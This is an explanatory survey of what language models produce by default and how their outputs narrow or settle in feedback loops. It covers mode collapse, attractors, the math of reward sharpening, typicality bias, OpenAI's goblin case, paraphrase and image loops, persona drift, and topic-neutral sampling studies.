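# What language models drift toward by default, and whether it steers the goals that agents choose

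## What a default is, and the terms used to study it

A large language model is a program that continues text, and its default is what it tends to produce when the prompt leaves the matter open. A request to convert 100 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit leaves almost nothing open, so a competent model answers 212 nearly every time. Almost any text would satisfy the instruction "write anything", but over many runs some models keep returning to computer code, and others to fiction or exam questions. Researchers have looked for such habits in short samples of text, in long conversations between models, and in agents, which are models that act through tools. The practical worry is mostly about agents, because people give them loosely worded jobs and the model has to fill in whatever the instructions leave out.

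People often make open-ended requests, which several different answers could satisfy. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sorted 37,426 queries that people had sent to GPT-4 and identified 26,070 as open-ended and 8,817 as closed. They had filtered the pool for quality and reworded ambiguous queries, so the ratio is weak evidence about chatbot use as a whole, but the open-ended requests originated with users rather than being invented for an experiment.

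### How a model picks the next token

A language model writes one token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, describes how. The model takes in all the text so far and computes a raw score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. A decoder then draws one token with a pseudo-random number generator and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible continuations of twenty tokens.

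Temperature is a setting that reshapes the probabilities before the draw. If $Q(x)$ is the model's own probability for token $x$, then, in the form that *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives, temperature $t$ replaces it with

$$Q_t(x) = \frac{Q(x)^{1/t}}{\sum_{y} Q(y)^{1/t}}$$

A temperature of $t = 1$ leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. If three tokens have probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 per cent, they become roughly 91, 7 and 2 per cent at $t = 0.5$, and roughly 52, 28 and 20 per cent at $t = 2$. Temperature changes the gaps between the probabilities but not their ranking. As $t$ approaches zero, the decoder always takes the most likely token. Many experiments also use top-p sampling, which excludes the least likely tokens. With a top-p of 0.9, the decoder draws only from the smallest group of most likely tokens that together hold at least 90 per cent of the probability.

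A default is a property of these probabilities, so a single run in which a model writes about the sea is not evidence of one, but three hundred such runs in a thousand would be. Users cannot always change the sampling settings. Anthropic's *Migration guide* for developers states that Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 reject any request that sets temperature or top-p to a non-default value, so outside researchers can observe those models at only one setting.

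### Base models, post-training and chat templates

Developers usually build a chat model in two stages. They first train a base model on a huge body of text, and this model only predicts how a text continues. In post-training, they train the base model further, on example conversations and on rewards for good answers, until it acts as an assistant. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, points out that the finished chat model is still continuing a sequence of tokens. Software turns the conversation into that sequence with a chat template, fixed markup that separates the user's messages from the assistant's. The template also has a place, usually at the top, for the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from whoever deploys the model. Templates differ even between models built from the same base model. If the software leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's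 turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

Chat templates matter when measuring defaults. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, used topic-neutral prompts, which name no subject and imply no correct answer (for example, "Actually,"). When they put a prompt like "Let's think step by step." inside a standard chat template, the models often just asked what the user would like to think through. Without the template, the models went on to write about some topic.

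The same researchers gave fourteen models the request "Write a metaphor about time." with and without the markup. With it, most answers described time as a river or a weaver. Without it, answers also described time as a mirror, an architect, a currency or a shadow. The models' weights were the same in both conditions, so a report of a model's default means little unless it includes the template, the system prompt and the sampling settings.

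### Mode collapse

The river and the weaver are a case of mode collapse, in which a model's outputs concentrate on a few likely answers where many would be acceptable. The term comes from work on generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older method for producing images. A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish those images from real ones. Real image collections have many peaks of probability, or modes (one for each breed of dog, say). According to *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018), mode collapse occurs when a generator produces samples from only some of those modes. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes total collapse as rare and partial collapse as common, for instance when a generator makes many images with the same colours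 and textures, or several views of the same dog.

The two uses differ because a GAN's training images show how much variety the generator should have, while with a language model somebody has to judge which answers would be acceptable or pick a comparison, such as the base model.

The term caught on for language models through a forum post, *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), by the researcher janus, who was then at the AI safety company Conjecture. The post compared two OpenAI models: davinci, a base model, and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had post-trained to follow instructions. At temperature 1, text-davinci-002 answered the question "are bugs real?" in almost the same way every time, saying that there is no one answer, and it often put more than 99 per cent of the probability on a single next token. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly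 evenly, with 42 slightly more likely than the rest, while text-davinci-002 made 97 much more likely than any other number. Rewording the prompt often changed the most likely number, usually to 33 or 42, but rarely made the choice much more random. An exception was a prompt that had the model imitate a Python interpreter.

Raising the temperature did not restore the variety, as it should have if the model was simply running at a lower effective temperature, which some readers had suggested to janus. At 1.4 little changed. At 1.9 the text soon became incoherent, and the parts that still made sense stayed close to the stock answer. The formula above shows how this can happen. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 99 per cent, one sensible alternative has just under 1 per cent, and 50,000 nonsensical tokens have one chance in a billion each. At temperature 1.4 the most likely token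 still gets about 95 per cent. At 1.9 it gets 50 per cent, the nonsensical tokens together get 46 per cent, and the sensible alternative gets only 4 per cent.

In the post's original title, janus attributed the observations to RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from a reward that reflects human raters' preferences. Within two weeks, janus had learned that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 that way. OpenAI had fine-tuned it on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that raters gave top marks. This rules out the explanation in the title but doesn't affect the observations. A footnote adds that davinci was probably not the model's base either, and that code-davinci-002, the more likely candidate, gave random numbers similar to davinci's.

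A follow-up from March 2023, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, weakened the case further. It tried the random-number prompt on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and the answers no longer concentrated on 97. Across four prompts, the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy (a measure of how evenly probability is spread over the options). The original post had also emphasized that text-davinci-002 kept cutting a story short by having the narrator leave. In the follow-up, the base model, davinci, ended six out of ten attempts at the same story with somebody leaving.

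A commenter objected that the follow-up measured the wrong thing. A model can have many options for each next word and still end every story in the same place, much as a chess grandmaster facing a weak opponent has many good moves that all lead to a win. The objection seems right, and it is the reason to define mode collapse over answers rather than tokens. It also means that two studies can disagree about whether a model has collapsed if one counts words and the other compares meanings. The 2022 post's vocabulary and way of looking at model behavior have mostly held up, but very little of what it said about causes has.

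### Attractors

The post also borrowed from the mathematics of dynamical systems, which studies processes that change according to a fixed rule. An attractor is a state, or a cycle of states, that such a process moves toward from many starting points. A pendulum with friction ends up hanging still wherever it starts, and settles again if nudged. The starting points that lead to a given attractor form its basin. A marble balanced on top of an upturned bowl is not at an attractor, because although it stays there if undisturbed, the slightest push sends it away for good.

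janus applied roughly this test to text. Working at temperature 0, where the model's output is fixed, janus changed a few words in the middle of the stock reply about bugs and let text-davinci-002 continue from there. After a small change the reply wandered briefly and came back to almost the same ending, that it is up to each individual to decide. A stranger insertion, about people who "naively believe mere shadows to be substance", led to a final sentence identical to the original one. At least one further change did knock the model out of the pattern, and it concluded that bugs probably are real. So the basin had an edge.

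The post also describes a more extreme case, which janus heard from Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI. Staff there had accidentally trained a model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment, and its text always reached a wedding party, whatever story it started from. No published data support the anecdote, and the prompts came only from a collection of fiction.

For language models, "attractor" remains an analogy. The state of the process is the whole text so far, which grows with every token and so never exactly recurs, and above temperature 0 the rule for choosing the next token involves chance. Attractors also may not be limited to post-trained models. janus found nothing comparable in the base model. In the 2023 follow-up, however, outputs fell into endless repetition of the same three or four sentences, which is about as close as text gets to a cyclic attractor, and this happened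 more often with the base model.

A model can also show mode collapse without having an attractor. Mode collapse means that a model's answers to one prompt are much alike, while an attractor is a state that a process moves toward from many different starting points. A model could give the same reply every time it is asked a particular question, yet end up somewhere different when it starts from another question.

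### Three claims that need separate evidence

Hydari and Iqbal describe an agent as a model in a loop. Software assembles a context from the goal, the conversation so far and the available tools. The model produces text, and the software parses it into an action such as a search or a code edit. The software then adds the result to the context for the next round. When a model runs in this loop, saying that it "has a default" can mean three things.

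A **default in text** is the content a model tends to produce when the prompt doesn't set a topic. Kwon and Zou gave OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models topic-neutral prompts without a template, and the models wrote about programming in 27.1 per cent of samples and mathematics in 24.6 per cent.

**A drift in a loop** is a tendency that grows stronger as a model's output is fed back in as input. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude, left to talk to each other, tend toward gratitude, mystical language and finally silence, which Anthropic named the spiritual bliss attractor. Drift can also occur within a single text, because each new token becomes input for the next. Of the samples Kwon and Zou collected, 6.8 per cent contained a phrase repeated at least five times in a row, and in more than 96 per cent of those, the repetition continued until the text reached its length limit.

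**A bias in action** means that a model's leanings change which goals and subtasks an agent picks. Suppose a user tells a coding agent to "improve this project", which has slow pages, thin documentation and a list of reported bugs. If one model adds new tests in nearly every run, and another with the same tools and instruction nearly always rewrites the documentation, then the model is determining a choice that the user left open. A difference between two runs would not be enough to show this, because chance alone can send a coding agent to different files for the same issue, as Hydari and Iqbal explain. A bias has to persist when many runs are pooled.

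The topics a model favours do not show which goals it will favour as an agent. GPT-OSS wrote about law in less than 0.2 per cent of its samples, but that does not make it likely that an agent running on GPT-OSS would avoid the legal part of a job. The probabilities that follow "Actually," form a different distribution from those that follow a contract, a list of tools and an instruction to find the risky clauses, and a lean in one does not limit the other. Kwon and Zou make the related point that topical preference does not reliably track competence, since GPT-OSS is not necessarily worse than other models on legal benchmarks. This is weaker support than it may look, because they cite a benchmark without reporting scores, and because a model might be excellent at legal analysis and still never choose it when free to do so.

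In an agent loop, a model's habits in text can differ from its habits in action. Many different texts parse into the same action, so an agent whose plans all open with the same stock phrase may still be doing varied work. The agent also receives error messages and search results that the model did not write, which two copies of a model in conversation never get. Post-training on programming tasks could leave a model with a habit of writing tests that would never appear in a sample of its free writing, so a model with unremarkable favourite topics may still be biased as an agent. Small leanings may not average out over a long job, because a slight preference for one first search over another can determine which files the agent ever opens.

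## Why training narrows output and why feedback loops settle

Even a base model has leanings, because some continuations are more common than others in the text it learns from. Post-training often makes these leanings stronger. For example, the math of reward training means that even a mild bias in the people who rate the answers can be enough to strengthen them.

### How rewards sharpen a model's leanings

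Developers who train a model on rewards want high-scoring answers, but they don't want the model to stray into gibberish that happens to score well. So they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. Fix a prompt, and let $p(y)$ be the probability that the trained model gives answer $y$, $p_{\text{base}}(y)$ the base model's probability for it, and $r(y)$ its reward. Training then looks for the $p$ that maximises

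$$J(p)=\sum_y p(y)\,r(y)\;-\;b\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{base}}(y)}$$

The left-hand sum is the average reward. The right-hand sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far $p$ is from the base model. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The number $b$ sets how heavily that distance counts. To find the best $p$, define

$$p^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/b}$$

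where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for $r(y)$ and putting the result into $J$ leaves

$$J(p)=b\log Z\;-\;b\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p^*(y)}$$

$Z$ does not depend on $p$, and the remaining sum is the divergence of $p$ from $p^*$, which is smallest when $p = p^*$. So $p^*$ is the optimum. Training multiplies each answer's base probability by a factor that grows with its reward, and a smaller $b$ makes the factors more extreme.

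At the optimum of this kind of training, two answers that earn the same reward keep the relative probabilities they had in the base model. The training should therefore not narrow the choice among equally rewarded jokes about coffee.

It will do so if raters favour familiar text. Suppose the reward is $r(y)=u(y)+a\log p_{\text{base}}(y)$, where $u(y)$ is how good the answer really is and $a$ is the strength of the raters' preference for text that the base model finds likely. Since $e^{(a/b)\log p_{\text{base}}}$ is just $p_{\text{base}}^{\,a/b}$, the optimum becomes

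$$p^*(y)\;\propto\;p_{\text{base}}(y)^{\,1+a/b}\;e^{u(y)/b}$$

Suppose three equally good jokes have base probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and $a$ is twice $b$, so the exponent is 3. The cubes are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which rescale to about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The most likely joke goes from half of all answers to nearly four fifths, even though people think it is no better than the other two.

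Raising probabilities to the power 3 has the same effect as sampling at a temperature of one third. A user could undo this sharpening for one-token answers by sampling at temperature 3. This doesn't work for longer answers, because the exponent applies to the probability of a whole answer, while temperature applies to one token at a time, and a token's probability is the combined probability of all the answers that could follow it.

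### Do raters prefer familiar text?

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) made this argument in *Verbalized Sampling* and called the raters' preference typicality bias. They expected this bias because people tend to like things they have met before and to judge statements that are easy to process as truer. To measure it, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and tested whether the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability was also rated more helpful.

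The more typical answer won more often than chance would explain. The estimate of $a$ was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer that was one standard deviation more typical had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of winning. In four more datasets, the preferred answer was the likelier one in 54 to 62 per cent of pairs. These datasets are weaker evidence because most of them have no separate correctness ratings, so a likelier answer may have won because it was better. One of them, UltraFeedback, used GPT-4 as the rater, so it provides little evidence about human psychology.

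Readers' tastes fit the idea too. Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026), in *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, paired ten prize-winning short stories with stories that GPT-4o wrote from the same premises. Readers who took "kitsch" to mean emotionally charged content picked GPT-4o's story as the kitschier one 85 per cent of the time, yet readers generally enjoyed the GPT-4o stories more. Klinge and colleagues also argue that predicting the next token already favours conventional text. They are right about the most likely output, but a perfect predictor sampled at temperature 1 would still produce unusual stories as often as they occur in its training data, so something other than next-token prediction must make them rarer.

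It is unclear how much of the narrowing typicality bias explains, because the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer, while the regression used the average per token. Suppose $b$ is 0.1. For a one-token answer, a weight of 0.57 gives an exponent of 6.7. Among answers of 200 tokens, the average is the total divided by 200, so the same weight gives an exponent of only about 1.03, which is comparable to lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.97. The HelpSteer result is therefore good evidence that the bias exists, but much weaker evidence that it is large enough to make a model write the same story over and over.

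### What else narrows the output

Zhang and colleagues' own data also point to other causes. They asked successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model whose developers released a version from each stage of training, to continue poems. They scored diversity as one minus the average similarity between the answers' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar ones lie close together). The score fell from 45.4 per cent for the base model to 20.8 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and to 10.8 per cent after preference training. Each stage roughly halved the score, but about 70 per cent of the total loss in percentage points came before preference training. A theory about raters choosing between answers can therefore explain at most the later loss.

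Imitating examples does not have to narrow a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) compared the variety of models' answers with the variety in the data they should match, and found that some models were too varied and others too narrow. Fine-tuning could bring both kinds closer to the target. So the drop in Tulu is probably related to its particular examples or their format, rather than to imitation itself.

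The chat format may be one cause of this narrowing. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues found that the role markers in chat templates make answers to open-ended prompts more alike, even at high temperatures. The metaphors of time that Kwon and Zou collected with and without the markup are consistent with this finding. The model was trained on many examples in which a certain kind of answer follows these markers, though the markers themselves don't indicate which metaphor is best.

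The variety does not disappear from the model, however. When a model was given the opening words "Without a goodbye," and asked for one short story at a time, it began three stories with a woman called Elara vanishing and her side of the bed being cold. Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, which means asking for several answers at once, each with its probability. With this method, the same opening led to an email from a friend moving to Patagonia, the last star going out, and a DJ collapsing at his turntables. On the poem task, the method kept Tulu's diversity at around 30 per cent after preference training, about two thirds of the base model's level.

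Their explanation is that a collapsed model still gives its most typical response, but the most typical response to a request for a spread of answers is itself a spread. Stating the probabilities may not matter much. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) measured how many of the valid answers a model covered, and found that verbalized sampling did about as well as simply asking for all the answers, or worse. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, the plain request covered 92.8 per cent of the valid answers and the version with probabilities covered 87.2 per cent. With Llama 8B, the version with probabilities was slightly ahead. Asking for many answers at once seems to be what helps, since the model then has its earlier answers in context as it writes each new one.

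### How a reward spread goblins

Typicality bias can only strengthen what the base model already favours, but rewards can also promote something unusual. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The habit grew in later models. The "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT offered at the time produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the uses of "goblin", nearly 80 times the rate in all other responses.

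OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. Its staff compared answers to the same training task with and without the creature words. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets they audited, the reward scored the answers with those words higher on average. The formula for $p^*$ shows why a small difference in reward can matter. If $b$ is 0.1, a bonus of 0.2 multiplies an answer's odds by $e^2$, or about 7.4.

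The formula treats each prompt separately, though, so it doesn't explain why goblins appeared for users who had never chosen the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions without that prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. OpenAI says the habit generalised and a feedback loop then reinforced it. Some rewarded answers contained goblins, the model began mentioning goblins more often, and OpenAI used some of its answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, and later found that the model also overused raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

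OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so the company had to add an instruction against mentioning goblins to Codex, its coding agent. The audit and the timing make OpenAI's explanation of where the habit began convincing. It is less clear how much the recycled answers added, because OpenAI doesn't describe a comparison with a model trained without them.

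### Why a small lean can take over a loop

OpenAI's loop ran through training, which changed the model's weights. Most loops in this field pass text around and leave the weights unchanged. A small bias can still come to dominate in these loops, and a simple calculation shows how.

Imagine a large number of conversations, none of which has touched on some theme, say the nature of consciousness. On each turn, a conversation outside the theme has a 10 per cent chance of entering it, and a conversation inside it has a 2 per cent chance of leaving. If $x_t$ is the share of conversations in the theme after $t$ turns, then

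$$x_{t+1}=0.98\,x_t+0.10\,(1-x_t)=0.10+0.88\,x_t$$

The theme appears in 10 per cent of the conversations after one turn, 39 per cent after five, 60 per cent after ten and about 82 per cent after thirty. Someone who sampled only opening replies would call it a minor interest. The theme becomes dominant because a conversation is less likely to leave it than to enter it. Both chances stay the same throughout, so the theme does not become more attractive over time. If the chance of leaving were also 10 per cent, the theme's share would never exceed half.

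The share approaches 83.3 per cent, the value at which arrivals and departures balance. This is a fixed point, a value that the rule maps to itself. The starting share doesn't matter, because each turn multiplies the distance to the fixed point by 0.88. Mathematicians call a rule that brings all points closer together in this way a contraction, and under mild conditions a contraction has exactly one fixed point. Other rules produce cycles. For example, a rule that turns a sentence into its exact opposite makes the process alternate between two states.

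*Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (Chytas and Singh, 2026) uses the word "attractor" in another sense, for convergence inside a model as it processes a single prompt. In Llama 3.1 8B, questions about Gandalf and about Mount Doom start with different internal representations, which become nearly the same by the 24th layer. This convergence across layers doesn't show that a conversation will converge from turn to turn.

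This calculation fits conversations only loosely. It assumes that the chance of leaving the theme depends only on whether the conversation is on it now. A model in conversation reads the whole transcript, so after twenty turns about consciousness it may be less likely to change the subject than after two. Therefore only a summary of the conversation settles, such as its topic, and two conversations with the same summary can continue differently. The calculation fits much better when the model sees only the most recent text, as in the simplest loop experiments.

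A loop that always picks the likeliest token and keeps its text below a fixed length must eventually repeat itself, because there are only finitely many texts that short. Once it returns to a text it has already produced, it goes through the same cycle forever. A cycle is therefore expected, though reaching it could in principle take longer than the age of the universe. The informative findings are how soon loops settle, how few states they settle into, and whether different starting points lead to the same states.

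### Paraphrasing and negation

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the paraphrase, and so on for 15 rounds. They tested models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families on 1,000 English sentences and several hundred Chinese ones. The models fell into two-step cycles, in which each paraphrase closely resembled the one two rounds earlier. Paraphrases of one sentence, for example, alternated between saying that the US Senate's filibuster serves as a "safeguard" and that it acts as a "protection".

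They measured periodicity as one minus the average edit distance between each text and the text two steps earlier, so exact repetition would score 1. On the English sentences, Llama 3 70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5 7B 0.86. The procedure may have encouraged the cycles, because the researchers generated ten candidates per round and passed on the most probable one. In a separate test, choosing among the candidates at random reduced the periodicity but did not eliminate it.

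Rotating among four differently worded prompts did not break the cycle, and neither did rotating among four models. Raising the temperature made successive texts differ more, but the alternation remained until the output became nonsense. Replacing 5 per cent of the text with synonyms after each round lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around lowered it to 0.62.

Wang and colleagues attribute the cycles to self-reinforcement, since the models grew steadily more confident in their paraphrases over the rounds. The task seems to set the length of the cycle. A paraphrase must differ from its source, so the model can't repeat the current text, but it can return to the previous version, which is always an acceptable paraphrase and by then a likely one. When the researchers also showed the model the previous version and required the new text to differ from both, the cycle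 grew from two steps to three. Polishing a text and translating it back and forth, which are also easy to reverse, gave two-step cycles too.

A loop that repeatedly negates its own text should be less likely to settle. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) ran two 50-step loops on a small model, DeepSeek-R1 8B, at temperature 0.8. Both started from a sentence about the power of music to connect people. In one loop, the model had to make the sentence slightly more natural while keeping its meaning. Successive sentences stayed similar, and the text settled into variations on music as a unifying force. In the other, the model had to summarise the text and then "negate its main idea completely in an abstract way". Successive sentences were very different, and the software found no clusters. Tacheny concluded that this second loop explores without ever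 settling, and that the prompt, rather than the model, determines which behaviour appears.

The full run, which Tacheny printed, looks much more orderly than that. Music is gone by the third step. From about the eleventh step, the text mostly alternates between claiming that reality is fixed and objective and claiming that it is subjective or chaotic. The clustering software could not have detected this, because it only counted texts as a cluster if neighbouring ones were similar, and here neighbouring texts make opposite claims. The obvious check would be to compare each sentence with the one two steps back, as Wang and colleagues did.

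So the negation loop is better described as a rough two-step cycle that also drifted to a new subject. The cycle comes from the instruction, as with paraphrasing. The drift to metaphysics is more interesting, because a sentence about music gives no reason to bring it up. The word "abstract" in the prompt is probably part of the reason. With only one model and one starting sentence, we can't tell whether sentences about other subjects would also have drifted to metaphysics.

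### Retelling and image loops

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* by Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) provides the best evidence about starting points among these experiments. They gave a model a text written by a human, passed the result to a fresh copy of the model, and continued for 50 steps. Each copy saw only the latest text and an instruction to rephrase it, take inspiration from it or continue it. They tested six models on 20 starting texts, with five chains for each text, and tracked the texts' toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

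They looked for attractors by fitting a straight line that predicts a property's value at the end of a chain from its value at the start. Suppose the line for positivity were $0.3+0.4\times$ the starting value. A text that starts at 0 would end at 0.3. If it went through more chains, it would reach 0.42, then 0.47, and eventually approach 0.5, which is the attractor's position. The attractor's strength is one minus the slope, or 0.6. A strength of 1 would mean that the starting value doesn't affect the final value.

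By this definition, every combination of model, task and property had an attractor. Attractors were strongest when the task was to continue a text, weaker when it was to take inspiration from the text, and weakest when it was to rephrase it. Of the four properties, toxicity had the strongest attractors and fell quickly to nearly zero. The result of a single step often did not predict the end of a chain. When the task was to take inspiration, texts by Mistral 7B were less toxic than texts by Llama 3 8B after one step but more toxic after nine.

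The measure of strength needs care, because a flat line shows only that the final texts no longer depend on where the chains started. Final texts scattered at random would also give a flat line, and the attractor would appear to be as strong as possible. For toxicity, the final values did cluster together. For positivity, the two Llama 3 models' texts split into a high group and a low group, which a single position cannot describe. Looser instructions were found to give stronger attractors, but the safest reading is that they make the final text depend less on the starting text. A model told to continue a story has to supply nearly all the content at each step, while one told to preserve the meaning adds little.

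Image loops are an extreme case because each step loses so much information. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) connected Stable Diffusion XL, which makes images from text, to LLaVA, which describes images in words. Each description became the prompt for the next image. They ran this loop 700 times for 100 iterations each, with varied starting prompts and seven temperatures. All the runs ended in what the researchers call "visual elevator music", generic pictures that fell into just 12 motifs, such as stormy lighthouses and palatial interiors.

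A caption leaves out most of what is in a picture, so the image model fills in the rest with what it usually draws. Any unusual detail missing from the caption is lost for good, while a lighthouse in a storm is easy to describe and redraw. In Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer*, Hintze attributes much of the convergence to the training data, specifically what people tend to photograph. The press account adds that the convergence also appeared with four other image models and four other captioning models, and with longer starting prompts.

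In longer runs of up to 1,000 iterations, a motif sometimes lasted for several hundred iterations and then suddenly changed to another generic one. An attractor in the strict sense would have been permanent. The motifs are more like the theme in the calculation above, which has a small chance of ending on each turn, and a run of 100 iterations is too short to show many of these changes.

### Trained character as a rival explanation

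All of this suggests that drift may come from small biases that accumulate as each step loses some information and the model fills the gap with what it predicts is likely. A rival explanation is that post-training gives a chat model a character, which stays mostly in the background while a person steers the conversation and which the model falls back on when nobody does. On this view, repetition only gives that character time to appear in the output.

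*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) describes two explanations from earlier research for why Claude's conversations with itself drift. Some writers attribute the drift to amplification, in which each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tendencies. Others see the assistant as an underspecified fictional character, which the model has to fill in with patterns from its training. Without a human partner, the model would then settle into whichever mode training had reinforced most.

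The best-known evidence about character in long conversations comes from *The Assistant Axis* by Lu and colleagues (2026). A model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations, and researchers can look for directions in those numbers that correspond to a trait. According to Ko and Geiping, Lu and colleagues identified a direction along which models drift during long conversations, particularly those that involve reflection on the model itself or emotionally vulnerable users.

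This supports the view that character can be measured inside a model and can change during a conversation. It fits less well with the rival explanation, that models fall back to a trained character, because Ko and Geiping describe persona drift as movement away from the personality the developer specified. The two are compatible if training reinforced a different personality from the one the developer intended, which the goblins show is possible. But researchers would then have to measure the reinforced character before the loop starts. Otherwise any end state could count as the model's true character, and no result could contradict the explanation.

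For the simplest loops, the evidence favours accumulation. The paraphrase cycle continued when four models from three developers took turns, which is hard to explain by the character of any one of them. An image generator has no assistant character, although the captioning model in the same loop was trained to follow instructions. Perez and colleagues also compared the base and post-trained versions of Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 70B. The base models had attractors too, so loops don't need post-training to settle. Post-training moved the attractors for length and reading difficulty, while those for toxicity and positivity stayed in roughly the same places. It also strengthened the pull toward low toxicity and weakened the pull on difficulty.

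That doesn't settle the question for conversations, where a model sees a long transcript and takes the role of a speaker. Both explanations may well be partly right, since a trained character is one possible source of the leanings that build up in a loop. But they make different predictions in some experiments.

One such experiment would remove the feedback but continue the conversation. A model would talk for thirty turns with a partner whose messages come from recordings of other conversations, so nothing the model writes would affect the messages it receives. The drift should weaken considerably if it depends on two speakers intensifying each other, but continue if the model is reverting to its character because no person is giving it directions.

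Researchers could also vary only the character by giving two copies of one base model different post-training. They would confirm from single answers that the characters differ, then run both copies in the same loop. Different end states would support the rival explanation, while the same end state would point to the shared training data. A quicker version of the test would be to hold a model's activations in their usual range along the assistant direction. If a conversation still reached its usual end state, a change of persona could not have caused it.

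The accumulation account also makes a numerical prediction. Researchers could start conversations at many different points and measure how often one turn takes a model into a theme and how often one turn takes it out. From those two rates, they could calculate, as above, how often conversations should be in the theme at turn thirty. If real conversations were there far more often, their history would be having an effect beyond the one-turn leanings.

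The cleanest experiment might follow the goblin example. A developer could train two copies of a model, identical except that one gets a small reward for using an arbitrary word, and then let each copy talk to itself. The developer would know the size and origin of the bias in advance, and nobody would mistake it for a deep feature of the model's character. If the rewarded copy used the word steadily more from turn to turn, well beyond its rate in single answers, that would be direct evidence that a feedback loop can amplify a small bias on its own.

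## Sampling experiments on open prompts

How far a model can drift in a loop depends partly on how strongly it leans in a single answer. Experimenters measure that leaning directly by giving the model the same open prompt many times and counting how often each kind of answer appears. The result depends heavily on how they word and format the prompt, and on what they compare the answers with.

### Prompts that name no topic

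Kwon and Zou collected 256,000 texts, 16,000 from each of sixteen models. They wrote 36 prompts in six styles: conversational openers ("Well,"), phrases from step-by-step reasoning ("Let's break this down."), stated wishes ("I want to talk about something."), vague questions ("Shall we explore something?"), openings of research papers ("This study analyzes") and punctuation alone (six prompts). For each sample, the software picked one of the 36 at random and passed it to the model without a chat template. The model then generated text at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9 until it stopped or reached 4,096 tokens.

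The models came from OpenAI's GPT-OSS, DeepSeek, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families. All are post-trained, and all have open weights, so no company's hidden system prompt could affect the results.

After cutting off repetitive passages, the researchers had GPT-OSS-120B label each text with a broad subject and a narrower topic. Because GPT-OSS-120B was also one of the models being tested, they had Claude and Gemini models relabel about 33,000 of the texts. All three labellers agreed on the subject 63 per cent of the time, and many disagreements were between related subjects such as medicine and biology. The labels are reliable enough to establish large differences between model families, but not differences of one or two percentage points.

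More than half of GPT-OSS's texts were about programming or mathematics, compared with 22.7 per cent of Qwen's, 19.9 per cent of DeepSeek's and a smaller share of Llama's. Llama wrote more about literature (9.1 per cent), psychology (7.6) and philosophy (6.7). DeepSeek wrote about religion in 4.6 per cent of its texts, compared with 2.6 per cent for Qwen, 1.9 for Llama and less than 0.05 for GPT-OSS. Qwen often produced multiple-choice exam questions, which Kwon and Zou suspect were common in its training data.

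Only GPT-OSS has a default topic in a strong sense. Literature was Llama's most common subject but accounted for less than a tenth of its texts, and across all the models, 123 subject labels each applied to at least 50 texts. The model families still have distinct profiles. A simple classifier given only a text's embedding identified the right family 80.4 per cent of the time, whereas always guessing Qwen, which supplied seven of the sixteen models, would have been right about 44 per cent of the time. The classifier identified the individual model less often (49.6 per cent), because models in the same family mostly write about the same things even when they differ greatly in size.

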